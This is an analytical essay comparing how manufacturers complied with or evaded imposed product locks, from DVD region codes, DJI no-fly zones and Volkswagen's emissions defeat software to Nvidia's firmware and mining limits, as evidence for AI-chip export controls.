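Nvidia could have sold its gaming cards without a mining limiter, as AMD did. Other makers have had less choice, because a government or another industry with some power over them wanted the restriction. Makers of DVD players, the drone company DJI and Volkswagen gave up the restriction or cheated. Makers of photocopiers, satellite-navigation receivers and encryption software complied, some of them for decades. Most of these companies would have suffered little of the harm the restriction was meant to prevent, and an AI chipmaker under an export rule is in a similar position.

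### Region codes on DVD players

In the 1990s, film studios usually released a film at different times in different countries, so an American DVD could be on sale while the film was still in cinemas in Europe or Asia. Prices also varied by country. Australia's consumer regulator found that discs costing about $20 in the United States sold for the equivalent of up to $26 in Australia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EU Looking at Studios' DVD Prices for Europe*.

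To keep these markets apart, the companies that designed the DVD divided the world into six regions. A disc carries a flag for each region where it may play, and the player compares the flags with its own setting. A disc bought at Heathrow airport (region 2) will not play on a machine sold in the United States (region 1).

Companies that only made players had nothing to gain from region control, but they accepted it so that their players could show Hollywood films, according to Yu's law article *Region Codes and the Territorial Mess* (2012). The studios held back their films until makers accepted copy protection. The studios then encrypted the discs, so a maker needed a licence to obtain the keys, and the licence also required region control. Buyers disliked region control, but they would have had even less use for a player that could not show Hollywood films.

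The region check was separate from the encryption and much weaker. Warren (2000), in the technical note *EFF Question "Tech" 1*, wrote that no one had prescribed a method for the check, so the way to disable it differed from player to player. Some players had a switch inside, and others had an option in the setup screen. According to an article that LinuxSecurity reposted in 2002, most makers saved money by building one worldwide model and setting its region at the last minute. They did not approve the unlocking codes on the internet but seemed to "turn a blind eye" to them, according to the same article.

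Some makers probably helped spread the codes. BBC News reported that retailers got the codes "directly or indirectly" from the manufacturers and often put them in the box on a photocopied slip. The UK sales manager of CyberHome, a German company whose players were easy to unlock, said the company did not officially acknowledge this "for legal reasons".

The Register's *Tesco slams 'unnecessary' DVD zoning* (2000) shows what an unlockable DVD player could be worth. Tesco, the British supermarket chain, put a £179.99 Wharfedale player on sale on a Thursday and claimed to have sold thousands by the following Monday. Even 2,000 sales would have brought in about £360,000. A Wharfedale representative called the player "easily hackable" but said, "It was not our intention as a manufacturer." This may be true, since many makers used the same LSI Logic chip. An outsider cannot easily tell a cheap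 shared design from a deliberate loophole, and Wharfedale had little reason to fix either while the player was selling so well.

Yu cites an estimate that, in most countries outside the United States, owners had modified or could modify more than half of all players. Another estimate for Europe was 64%, though the share was falling. Many of those owners may never have changed the setting, but the lock no longer stopped most people who wanted to play a foreign disc. Few Americans had a reason to bypass the lock, because they got most films first and paid less for them.

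The penalty for a maker was loss of its licence, but this was slow and clumsy to apply. The licensing body could ask a court to end a licence after giving the maker notice and a chance to correct the fault. It could also remove a maker's key from future discs, but then new films would not play on any of that maker's machines, including unmodified ones. In its *Submission to Digital Agenda Review* (2003), the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) wrote that it knew of no action by studios or equipment manufacturers to stop people from modifying players.

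The studios bore the loss, and they ended up maintaining the lock themselves. In October 2000, The DVD Journal's *Dateline* (2000) reported that Warner was adding a check to its American discs so that they would play only on machines that clearly identified themselves as unmodified region 1 players. Warner could make this change without asking the player manufacturers to do anything. *Warner attempts to out-hack DVD hackers* (2000), a blog post, quoted a complaint in a leaked company document about retailers "openly marketing these non-complying players".

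The makers had different amounts at stake. Sony owned both a film studio and an electronics business, and Yu suggests that such a company might keep multi-region players off the market to protect its film profits. Lesser-known brands without a studio, such as Apex Digital, CyberHome and Malata, usually sold them. Comparing these makers is close to an ideal test of whether the stake matters, because they faced the same restriction but differed in what they lost when it failed. However, small brands also competed harder on price and had less of a reputation to protect. Samsung is a useful check because it was a large company without a Hollywood studio, and The Register listed its players among those that owners could convert with the remote control.

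Sony defended region control on the PlayStation, where the same mechanism also blocked copied games. *Region Control Demystified*, a Stanford student project, asked why the film industry fought ways around DVD region control so fiercely when console makers seemed to let customers import Japanese games. But when an Australian seller named Stevens supplied chips that defeated the PlayStation mechanism, Sony sued him. An appeal court ruled for Sony in 2003, and the ACCC objected that the decision protected region control along with copy protection. Australia's High Court reversed the ruling in 2005. DVD players handled the two functions separately, so an owner could switch off region control without disabling copy protection.

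The region check still causes trouble for people who don't know how to remove it. The Federation of Victorian Film Societies' *DVD Regional Coding and How to Beat It* (2026) tells Australian film clubs what to do when a disc will not play. The ACCC has called single-region players anti-competitive, and the federation says that all players sold in Australia "should" handle every region, putting the word in quotation marks itself. The industry cut the number of regions to three for Blu-ray, the DVD's successor, and studios released many Blu-ray discs without a region code.

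### No-fly limits on DJI's drones

DJI, a Chinese company, is the largest maker of consumer drones. For more than a decade its drones used satellite navigation to compare their position with a map of restricted areas, such as those around airports. Fortune (2015) reported that a drone near a restricted area would warn its pilot and would not enter, and that DJI was about to send American and European customers a "mandatory" update to the system.

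DJI (2025) dates its geofencing system to 2013 and calls it a voluntary safety feature. The EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes "Geo-Fencing" From DJI Drones In The U.S.* dates it to 2015, after a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn. Both dates could be right if DJI began with a few airports and expanded the system after the crash. Within days of the crash, DJI announced an update to block flights over central Washington.

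Aviation authorities and police welcomed the limits, but no American law required them. The limits also annoyed legitimate customers. A surveyor or fire crew with official permission to fly near an airport still had to ask DJI to unlock the drone. DJI kept its system even though a competitor, Autel, advertised drones without forced limits. In 2017, when hobbyists and a Russian company were offering ways around the system, DJI released new firmware and withdrew older versions from its servers.

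On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing the no-fly zones in its American apps with "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots now get an alert and can fly on. DJI said this put control "back in the hands of the drone operators", who are legally responsible for the flight. It also argued that governments no longer needed its help, because they had written proper drone rules and because drones now broadcast an identifying signal, Remote ID, that helps authorities find the pilot.

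DJI might have had other reasons too. In December 2024 Congress passed a law that could block new DJI products from the American market unless a security agency cleared the company within a year. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, it is unclear whether American restrictions contributed to the decision. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) called the change surprising because it came while drones were interfering with the response to the Los Angeles wildfires.

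The European dates weaken the idea that DJI was simply retaliating. It had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The rest of the European Union followed in the same month as the United States. However, the threat of a ban by Congress may have removed a reason to treat the United States differently, because DJI would have had little goodwill left to protect by enforcing American airspace rules.

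By DJI's dating, the hard limits lasted at least eleven years in the United States. They ended for nearly everyone at once because DJI could use its update system to remove them from drones it had already sold. Owners who never installed the update kept the old limits. DJI's one release unlocked far more drones than hackers had in years of bypassing the limits one drone at a time.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

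American law limits the nitrogen oxides that a car may emit. The equipment that cleans a diesel's exhaust makes the car more expensive and can use more fuel or need regular refills of a chemical. As with a lock, the government was asking a maker to restrict its own product at the expense of some sales, although this equipment doesn't stop the owner from doing anything. The government checked compliance by testing cars before they went on sale.

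Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and turned the cars' full emissions controls on only during them, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's software could recognise this much more easily than Nvidia's limiter could recognise cryptocurrency mining, because regulators, unlike miners, did not disguise what they were doing.

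The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists the four-cylinder cars as model years 2009 to 2015, and the EPA later added larger engines. Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a Congressional Research Service note, that Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

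In its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had turned to the software when they realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American standard and attract enough customers. The owners got the performance they had paid for, so they had no reason to complain.

The law allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for 480,000 cars. If honest equipment had cost Volkswagen $300 more per car (an invented figure), cheating would have saved it $144 million. A company that weighed only those two sums would cheat if it thought the chance of paying the full penalty was below 0.8%. That threshold rises if the company also counts the sales it would have lost with an honest engine. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars and other remedies in 2016, and to pay $4.3 billion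 in penalties in 2017. The total of up to $19 billion is more than 130 times the hypothetical saving.

Volkswagen had some reason to see the risk as low. The EPA relied mainly on laboratory tests, and the cheating went undiscovered for about six years. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and in 2014 they published results that did not match the laboratory's. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulators found that the recall had not fixed them. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

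The EPA then told all vehicle manufacturers that it was adding checks for such software to its testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. It had known of the problem since at least 1998, when seven makers of heavy truck engines agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties over software that relaxed emissions controls during motorway driving.

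### Banknotes in copiers and image software

By the 1990s colour copiers were good enough for an office worker to make passable counterfeit banknotes. Central banks responded by adding a pattern of small rings to their notes, and copier makers built machines that do not copy a page containing it. The makers did not publicise this feature. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out the pattern in 2002 by experimenting with a copier.

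A group of central banks then developed separate detection software for personal computers and supplied it to companies that make printers and image editors. Adobe added it to the version of Photoshop released in 2003 without telling customers. Some of them discovered it in January 2004, when the program would not open pictures of banknotes, and Adobe confirmed that it had added the feature at the central banks' request. Adobe kept the feature despite customers' complaints about the secrecy and possible false alarms.

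No American law required Adobe to do this, but refusing would have gained it almost nothing, because very few people buy an image editor to copy money. The central banks had also done the development work. Adobe's main risk was bad publicity if counterfeiters used its product, and with so little to gain by refusing, that was enough reason to agree.

The restriction has lasted more than twenty years, mainly because few customers want to remove it. A determined user can switch to a free program such as GIMP, which has no detector, so Adobe has no need to pursue these people. Serious counterfeiters have printing presses, so the lock mostly deters the casual copying that worried central banks.

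### Speed and altitude limits in navigation receivers

A satellite-navigation receiver that works at a missile's speed and altitude can guide the missile. American export rules classed a receiver as military equipment if it could produce a position above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) while moving at 1,000 knots (about 1,850 kilometres an hour) or more. Hobbyists still call these the CoCom limits, after the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. Makers that wanted to sell ordinary receivers abroad wrote firmware that stops reporting a position beyond the limits.

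The speed and altitude limits cost makers hardly any sales. Phones and cars never come close to them, and airliners stay within them, flying at about 500 knots and 40,000 feet. Companies that launch satellites can buy unrestricted receivers under a licence. The customers who notice are mostly amateurs who send up weather balloons, which rise to 30 kilometres but drift slowly. The rule applied to receivers that worked beyond both limits together, and a balloon breaks only the altitude limit, but some makers cut off the signal on altitude alone. The simpler check kept them safely within the law, and there were too few balloonists to make a more precise one worthwhile.

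The limits have been standard for more than thirty years, partly because few people attack them. Most people who want to exceed them can apply for a licence or write their own receiver software for general-purpose radio equipment. The limits also do not affect slow weapons, such as attack drones that fly at less than 200 kilometres an hour, which can use the same receivers as delivery vans.

### Exported encryption in the 1990s

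The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996, because spies and armies used it and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading foreign messages. From 1992, software companies could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys in products the same companies sold at home would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long to search.

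Netscape, then the leading browser company, made one version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. As a compromise, IBM's Lotus division gave foreign customers of its Notes email software 64-bit keys, but the program sent 24 of those bits in a form the NSA could read, leaving the agency only 40 to search. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, showed how little protection 40 bits gave by using spare computers to find the key to a single Netscape message in eight days.

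A National Research Council committee estimated in 1996 that the restriction cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales. Foreign competitors were under no such rule, and companies in Finland, Ireland and Israel sold full-strength products. Foreign customers also knew they were getting an inferior version from American companies.

American companies still obeyed, at least in what they shipped. An illegal export could bring a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad, but never charged him. Breaches were also easy to prove, because anyone could get the exported program and check the length of its keys.

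The companies focused on changing the rule. Software makers lobbied Congress with civil liberties groups, while the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in court. In 1996 the government moved most encryption from the weapons list to ordinary export controls and allowed exports with 56-bit keys by companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In January 2000 it began allowing exports of retail products with keys of any length after a review.

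The companies cared less about what happened to the software after they sold it. Copies of Netscape's American version circulated abroad, and a free Australian program called Fortify restored full-strength encryption to the export version. Netscape lost nothing when a foreign customer restored the encryption, and the customer was probably happier with the product. The law punished the export of strong encryption, so Netscape had met its obligation once it shipped the weaker program.

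### Comparing the cases

| Restriction | Who wanted it | Sales it cost the maker | Were rivals under the same rule? | Did honest customers notice? | Penalty | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD region codes | Film studios | Many for small brands, few for makers with a studio | Yes, on paper | Yes, outside the United States | Loss of licence, seldom if ever applied | About three years before British supermarkets sold unlockable players |
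| DJI's no-fly limits | Aviation authorities and police | Some | No | Yes | None in law | At least eleven years, until DJI removed them |
| Diesel emissions controls | American regulators | Many | Yes | They would have, if the controls had worked | Up to $37,500 a car | Never, outside the test |
| Banknote detection | Central banks | Almost none | No, makers joined voluntarily | Rarely | None in the United States | More than 20 years |
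| Navigation limits | The United States and its allies | Almost none | Mostly | Rarely | Criminal | More than 30 years |
| Encryption limits | The American government | At least a few hundred million dollars a year across the industry | American rivals only | Yes, abroad | Criminal | About eight years in exported products, until the government relaxed them |

The effect on sales explains five of the six outcomes. Manufacturers kept restrictions that cost them nothing and escaped or dropped those that lost them customers. The exception is encryption, where companies complied despite giving up a great deal of revenue.

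Grouping the cases by whether honest customers noticed the restriction gives nearly the same result, with the same exception. The two factors are hard to separate because a restriction reduces sales mostly by annoying or disappointing people who wanted the product for ordinary reasons. Volkswagen is hard to classify. Its customers noticed nothing, but only because the company had switched off the controls that would have made its cars more expensive or less pleasant to drive.

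The table shows little sign that companies comply more when a rule binds all their competitors, though such a rule should help, since no company then loses customers to a less scrupulous one. Every carmaker faced the same emissions standard, yet Volkswagen cheated, as the seven truck-engine companies had before it. Adobe complied although makers of other image editors did not have to, and American encryption companies complied while foreign competitors took their customers. A common rule may still matter when regulators check every company equally well. Makers of DVD players were all supposed to follow the same licence, but the honest ones lost sales to those that let owners unlock their players.

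The size of the penalty alone is a poor predictor of compliance. Volkswagen cheated even though it risked the largest fine, and Adobe complied with no fine at risk. The penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, which is the figure used in calculating the stake, is a better predictor. Customs officials could prove an encryption breach by examining one copy of the program, but the EPA had to measure a car's emissions while it was driven on a road, and for years it seldom did.

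These results suggest that a maker will keep an imposed lock if the lock costs it almost nothing, or if a breach is both easy to detect and severely punished. Banknote detection meets the first condition, encryption meets the second, and navigation limits meet both. DVD players and Volkswagen's cars meet neither.

The compliant companies, however, did very little to enforce their locks after the sale, and only DJI spent money on defending its lock for long. Adobe and the receiver makers had few attackers, and Netscape had no duty to stop Fortify. Their record is good evidence that makers will build a lock they are told to build, but much weaker evidence that they will spend money defending it against people who want to break it.

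### How much six cases can support

A rule could fit this well by chance. If coin tosses decided whether each of the four explanations applied in each case, a given explanation would match all six outcomes 1 time in 64, and at least one of the four would do so about 6% of the time. Allowing any two explanations joined by "and" or "or" raises that to as much as 14%. The combined rule is even more flexible because it also depends on how easily someone can detect a breach, a factor added only because the size of the penalty alone could not explain why Volkswagen cheated.

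The entries are also judgements rather than yes-or-no facts. DJI's lost sales are listed as "some" because nobody outside the company knows the number. Someone who already knows the outcome will tend to settle such doubts in favour of the theory. The outcomes are uncertain too. DVD region codes count as a failure, yet Sony and other large companies mostly kept the restriction on their players.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because three successes and three failures can't show how often makers comply in general. The well-documented cases are also the ones that caused a scandal, a lawsuit or a political campaign, so quiet compliance and quiet cheating are probably both missing. In 2013, before its cheating was discovered, Volkswagen would have been counted among the companies that complied. Undiscovered cheating is less likely with the other three restrictions, since anyone can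 try to copy a banknote or check the length of a key, and balloonists regularly test the navigation limits.

DJI's behaviour before 2025 contradicts the combined rule, under which it should have dropped the limits within a year or two. It kept them for at least eleven years and repaired the lock when people found ways round it, even though the lock inconvenienced good customers, gave Autel something to advertise and carried no legal penalty. DJI most likely kept the limits because it feared worse rules if one of its drones hit an airliner. If so, the combined rule omits the cost of a possible future law, weighted by the chance that an accident will bring it about. That cost falls once the authorities have written their rules, which would explain why DJI removed the limits in Europe and America soon after drone law had matured there.

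BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi had the same motive in the late 1980s, when they informally agreed to limit their fastest cars to 250 kilometres an hour while campaigners were calling for a general speed limit on German motorways. No law required the limit and there was no fine for breaking it, Porsche stayed out, and the customers who noticed were the ones paying most for speed. The limit is still standard on many of the three companies' cars, although they now sell an optional package that raises it.

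## Separating the maker's effort from good design and weak attackers

How long a lock lasts depends on its design, how hard people attack it and how much work the maker puts into defending it. These causes tend to be correlated. A maker with a lot to lose usually buys a better design and spends more on upkeep, and its product is often popular enough to attract more attackers. An outsider can therefore easily credit the wrong cause when a lock lasts.

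If an analysis leaves out something that affects the outcome, it attributes the missing effect to something it includes. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias (Furia and Torkar, 2025, *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering*). Accounts of hardware locks usually leave out the maker's effort, because makers publish so little about it.

### How leaving out effort misleads

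The four locks in this table are invented. Each is graded from 0 to 3 on its design, its maker's effort and attackers' interest. Each point for design or effort adds two years to a lock's life, and each point for attackers' interest takes away one.

| Invented lock | Design | Effort | Attackers' interest | Years it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap gadget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mid-priced device | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
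| Best-selling console | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Chip with an imposed lock | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who recorded only the design and lifespan of the first three locks would conclude that each grade of design adds three years, when it actually adds two. A government that copied the console's design for a lock it imposed would expect the lock to last nine years, but it would last only three. Studying more consoles and gadgets would not correct the mistake, because in all of them better design comes with more effort from the maker.

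Analyses that ignore the attackers can make defensive effort look useless or even harmful. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021. In the raw answers, firms with more security precautions were more likely to have had to deal with a cyberattack. Attractive targets buy more protection, and many firms buy it only after an attack.

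To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used a security guide the Israeli government issued in 2017. They compared firms that said they had fully implemented it with firms that knew of it but had not, since the first group probably had its precautions in place before the period the survey covered. They also controlled for size, industry and internet use. They found that more precautions meant fewer incidents. For the riskiest firms, adopting all six basic precautions cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. But a firm that works through a guide of more than 140 pages is probably careful in ways the survey didn't count, so these results may overstate the effect of the precautions themselves.

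The same reversal appears in research on cyber risk. *SoK*, a review of that research by Woods and Böhme, reports that simple correlations make security spending and installing updates look harmful until the analyst accounts for how exposed each organisation is.

### Signs of effort that an outsider can see

| Sign | What it may show | How it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Time from break to fix | Engineers were ready and had permission to act | A shallow flaw is quick to fix, and a slow maker may not know how the attackers got in |
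| New chip revisions | The maker paid to correct what an update could not reach | Makers also revise chips to cut costs, and devices already sold stay open |
| Bounties | The maker wants to hear about flaws | The offer may leave out the lock itself |
| Lawsuits | The maker will spend money to stop sellers | Lawyers may be standing in for engineers, or no law may apply |
| Staff | People work on the lock full time | Some of them may be producing evidence of care, as British banks did with their security modules |
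| Declared exclusions | The maker has thought about which attacks it can stop | It can exclude whatever it expects to fail |
| Admitted failures | The company checks its own lock | Many companies admit only what outsiders have already proved |

NiceHash, the company that fully unlocked Nvidia's mining-limited cards, did not reveal its method. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumed that NiceHash wanted to make the unlock harder for Nvidia to fix. If so, Nvidia's silence afterwards is weaker evidence about its willingness to defend the lock than it first seems.

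A manufacturer's statement of which attacks it won't defend against is more useful when those attacks are expensive. Microsoft accepted that someone with a semiconductor laboratory might get into the Xbox One, but few owners have access to one. Nvidia announced a limit only on Ethereum mining, which miners could avoid for free by mining another currency.

A large number of updates also doesn't necessarily mean that a device is well protected. In *Console Hacking 2010*, the hackers bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) counted nine firmware updates for Nintendo's Wii in three years, and thought only one added a real new feature. The others were presumably meant mostly to block unofficial software. That suggests Nintendo put in a good deal of work, yet a million people were still using the hackers' main program for running such software. About 30 million of the 73 million Wiis had a flaw in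 their startup code that updates could not remove. Still, a million users is less than 2% of the consoles, and some owners must have given up because of the updates.

No single sign is reliable, so an outsider should look for several that agree. Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, faced this problem with 1,259 web-hosting companies, whose security budgets and staffing they could not see. Out-of-date publishing software, such as old versions of WordPress, seemed to lead to more phishing when they looked at it alone, but to less when they also counted how many sites used publishing software at all. Sites with such software are more complex and easier to attack, whether or not someone has updated them.

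They combined 15 indicators into four measures of effort. On the measure that covered patches to web applications, the best tenth of companies had a quarter as many phishing incidents as the worst tenth. Together, the four measures explained between 10% and 19% of the differences in abuse between companies, after allowing for size. A few dozen hardware locks are too few for the same statistics, which used 442,684 websites, but it still helps to combine several signs of effort. Nintendo corrected the Switch's chips within months, banned consoles and sued sellers, and these signs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

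### One maker with several locks

Comparing locks by the same company removes some differences between makers, such as engineering skill and budget. Nvidia is a good subject because it has put at least four locks on its graphics cards, each protecting something different.

**Signed firmware.** In 2014, Nvidia's GeForce 900 series introduced a small security processor inside the graphics chip. It stops the card from starting with firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* described this as a measure against counterfeiters, who could otherwise alter a cheap card's firmware and sell it as a better one. The signature check also kept owners from raising a card's power limit, and other locks, including the mining limiter, depended on it. It hurt honest users too. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature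 Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools*, volunteers writing an open-source Linux driver could offer only poor support for cards newer than 2013, because Nvidia had encrypted the firmware.

In August 2023, almost nine years after the lock appeared, two hobbyists independently released tools that got past it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) reported that the tools defeated the signature check only on cards up to the RTX 20 series, which dates from 2018. The two newer generations still rejected altered firmware, so Nvidia had already changed the check by 2020, whether or not it meant to stop such tools. On those newer cards, the most owners could do was install signed firmware intended for another company's version of the card. That mainly hurts the companies that sell premium versions, because Nvidia supplies the chip either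 way.

**Virtual graphics.** NVIDIA also sells software that divides one data-centre graphics processor among several virtual machines, so that many office workers can share it. The drivers normally allow this only on professional cards. In April 2021, *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* (Subramaniam, 2021) reported that a program had unlocked the feature on consumer cards by making them appear to be professional ones. *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* (Tom's Hardware) doubted that ordinary owners needed it, but suggested that someone with hundreds or thousands of consumer cards might try to sell remote desktops.

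Nvidia had a legal defence against such a business, because since late 2017 its consumer driver licence had forbidden use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency processing. A hobbyist could ignore this clause more safely than a company with a thousand cards. The program's support for newer chips also shrank. The first list of supported chips included one from the Ampere generation of 2020, but a later guide, *NVIDIA vGPU with the GRID 15.0 driver*, excluded Ampere cards that Nvidia didn't officially support and all cards from the next generation. Nvidia may have closed the gap on purpose, or the change may have been a side effect of a new way of sharing the chip.

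Nvidia's cards contain a circuit that compresses video, and the driver limits how many videos a consumer card may compress at once. Professional cards have practically no limit, which Techgage, a hardware site, called one of their "lesser-known perks". People who stream films from a home server to several screens run into the limit most often, and before 2020 some of them were patching the driver to remove it.

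Nvidia responded by loosening the lock. It raised the limit from two videos at once to three in June 2020 (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3*, 2020), later to five (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs*), and to eight in January 2024. One user in an Emby forum thread, *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 8 concurrent encoding sessions* (2024), thought Nvidia had realised it couldn't beat the people who patched the driver. Another explanation is that streaming had become a selling point for gaming cards and a limit of two was putting buyers off.

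| Nvidia's lock | What it protected | How long until a bypass | What Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | The brand, prices of better cards, and other locks | Almost nine years | Had already changed the check on newer cards |
| Virtual graphics | Sales of data-centre cards and licences | Public by April 2021 | Kept the restriction, and newer cards resisted the bypass |
| Video encoding | Some sales of professional cards | Before 2020 | Raised the limit three times |
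| Mining limiter | Supply for gamers, and sales of mining cards | Six months to 70% of full speed, 15 to 100% | Revised the cards in 2021, then removed the limit in 2022 |

Nvidia seems to have worked hardest on the lock that protected the most. This is only fair evidence, because checking a signature is also the easiest of these jobs to do well. The encoding limit is a better test, because enforcing it only requires counting to two or three, which is no harder than checking a signature. Since 2014 every new chip had contained a processor that might have enforced the count, but Nvidia left the limit in the driver, where owners could patch it out. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC* shows that the site's own tool for customising Nvidia drivers eventually offered the patch as an ordinary option. Nvidia chose to leave the limit weak, plausibly because it had little at stake.

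The mining limiter does not fit that explanation so well. Nvidia put more visible effort into it than into the encoding limit, releasing new cards in 2021 and a stricter detector in early 2022. But according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, miners soon recovered 90% of full speed even on the cards with the stricter detector. Nvidia had protected its firmware for almost nine years, so the limiter's failure within a year is further evidence that recognising mining was hard.

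### One lock before and after a change

The limiter also shows how a maker behaves when it no longer has a stake in the lock. Nvidia revised its cards when gamers couldn't find them, announced no repair to the limiter once shops had plenty, and removed the limit with a new driver in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped paying miners. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* tested the new driver on an offshoot of Ethereum, and an RTX 3080 Ti's speed rose from 75 million to more than 103 million guesses a second. PC Gamer rejected the theory that Nvidia wanted to sell leftover cards to miners, because mining lost money even at the higher speed.

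The maker's effort closely followed its stake here, but the attackers' reward vanished at the same time, so this case can't show how long a neglected limiter would have lasted. DJI's no-fly limits are a little more informative, because people still wanted to get around them in 2025, when DJI had less to fear from an accident and removed them. But Congress was threatening to ban DJI's products at about the same time, which may also have affected its decision.

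On the PlayStation 3, the attackers changed while the design and Sony's stake stayed much the same. In September 2009, nearly three years after the console went on sale, Sony released a slimmer model that could not run Linux. A device that let owners play copied games appeared in August 2010, and bushing and colleagues presented their own break that December. According to their slides, the PlayStation 3 lasted four years after launch, but only 12 months after Sony closed it. By the second measure, it did no better than the Xbox 360, which GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* said was hacked within a year, but still far better than the Wii, which lasted a month.

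One of the group, who went by marcan, wrote on Slashdot (2010) that no one who knew what they were doing had cared about the console while it ran Linux. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a blog post by a programmer from the same circle, argues that the PlayStation 3 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept Linux.

Hackers have a reason to tell it this way, since wanting to run Linux sounds better in court than wanting to copy games. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company had sold the first working device to people who wanted free games. One of them said he had built tricks into his own hack to discourage piracy, and admitted that this was a feeble attempt to protect himself. Sony had also cut the price when it introduced the slim model, so there were soon more owners who might buy such a device. Even allowing for all this, the PlayStation 3's security record in its first three years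 probably depended as much on its attackers as on its engineers.

### One rule applied to several makers

When several companies have to build the same lock under the same law or licence, an observer can look for differences in what each stood to lose. DVD players allow one such comparison. Samsung and the small brands, none of which owned a film studio, let owners switch off the region check more readily than Sony did.

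The American diesel rules allow another comparison, because BMW faced the same standard and the same weak laboratory test as Volkswagen. The West Virginia researchers who exposed Volkswagen also tested a BMW X5 on the road, and it stayed within the legal limit on most routes. The X5 cost far more than a Volkswagen saloon, so its price could more easily cover good exhaust equipment. BMW therefore had less to gain by cheating, which fits the claim about stakes. But this is only one model from one company, and BMW's managers may simply have been more honest.

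### The cases side by side

In this table, recovery means the maker got the lock working again for at least some users or in newer devices. The stakes listed are judgements based on the earlier accounts.

| Lock | Maker's stake | Main effort | First break | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP's ink check | Large | Regular firmware updates | By 2016 | Yes, repeatedly |
| DirecTV's cards | Very large | Four generations of cards, broadcast attacks, lawsuits | Within a few years | Yes, for a while each time |
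| First Xbox | Large | A revised startup chip | Under a year | Brief |
| Xbox 360 | Large | Yearly bans | About a year | Online play only |
| PlayStation 3 | Large | New keys, a lawsuit | About four years | Newer games and consoles |
| PlayStation 4 | Large | Software updates | By 2018 | Updated consoles |
| Xbox One | Large | Years of work before launch | More than 12 years | Not on the 2013 model |
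| Switch | Large | Corrected chips, bans, lawsuits | 13 months | Newer consoles |
| Nvidia's signed firmware | Moderate | Changes in new chips | Almost nine years | Newer cards |
| Nvidia's virtual graphics limit | Moderate | Licence terms, new chips | By April 2021 | Newer cards |
| Nvidia's encoding limit | Small | None visible | Before 2020 | No |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Small, then negative | Revised cards until early 2022 | Three weeks, by Nvidia's mistake | In 2021 only |
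| DVD region codes | Negative for most makers | None by most makers | By 2000 | Only through changes to the discs |
| DJI's no-fly limits | Moderate, then small | Firmware updates | By 2017 | Yes, until DJI removed them |
| Diesel emissions controls | Negative, as Volkswagen judged it | Work to evade the rule | From the first sale | Only under legal pressure |
| Export encryption | Large at the border, none afterwards | Separate weaker versions | By the late 1990s | Nobody tried |
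| Banknote detection | Slightly positive | Very little | No widespread break | Not needed |
| Navigation limits | Slightly positive | Very little | No widespread break | Not needed |

Attackers broke all eight locks at the top of the table, where the maker's own income was clearly at risk. This took from a few months to more than 12 years, so a large stake doesn't reliably predict when a lock will first fail. The makers of the two locks that held best had almost nothing to lose. Hardly anyone wanted to break those locks, and those who did could use other software instead.

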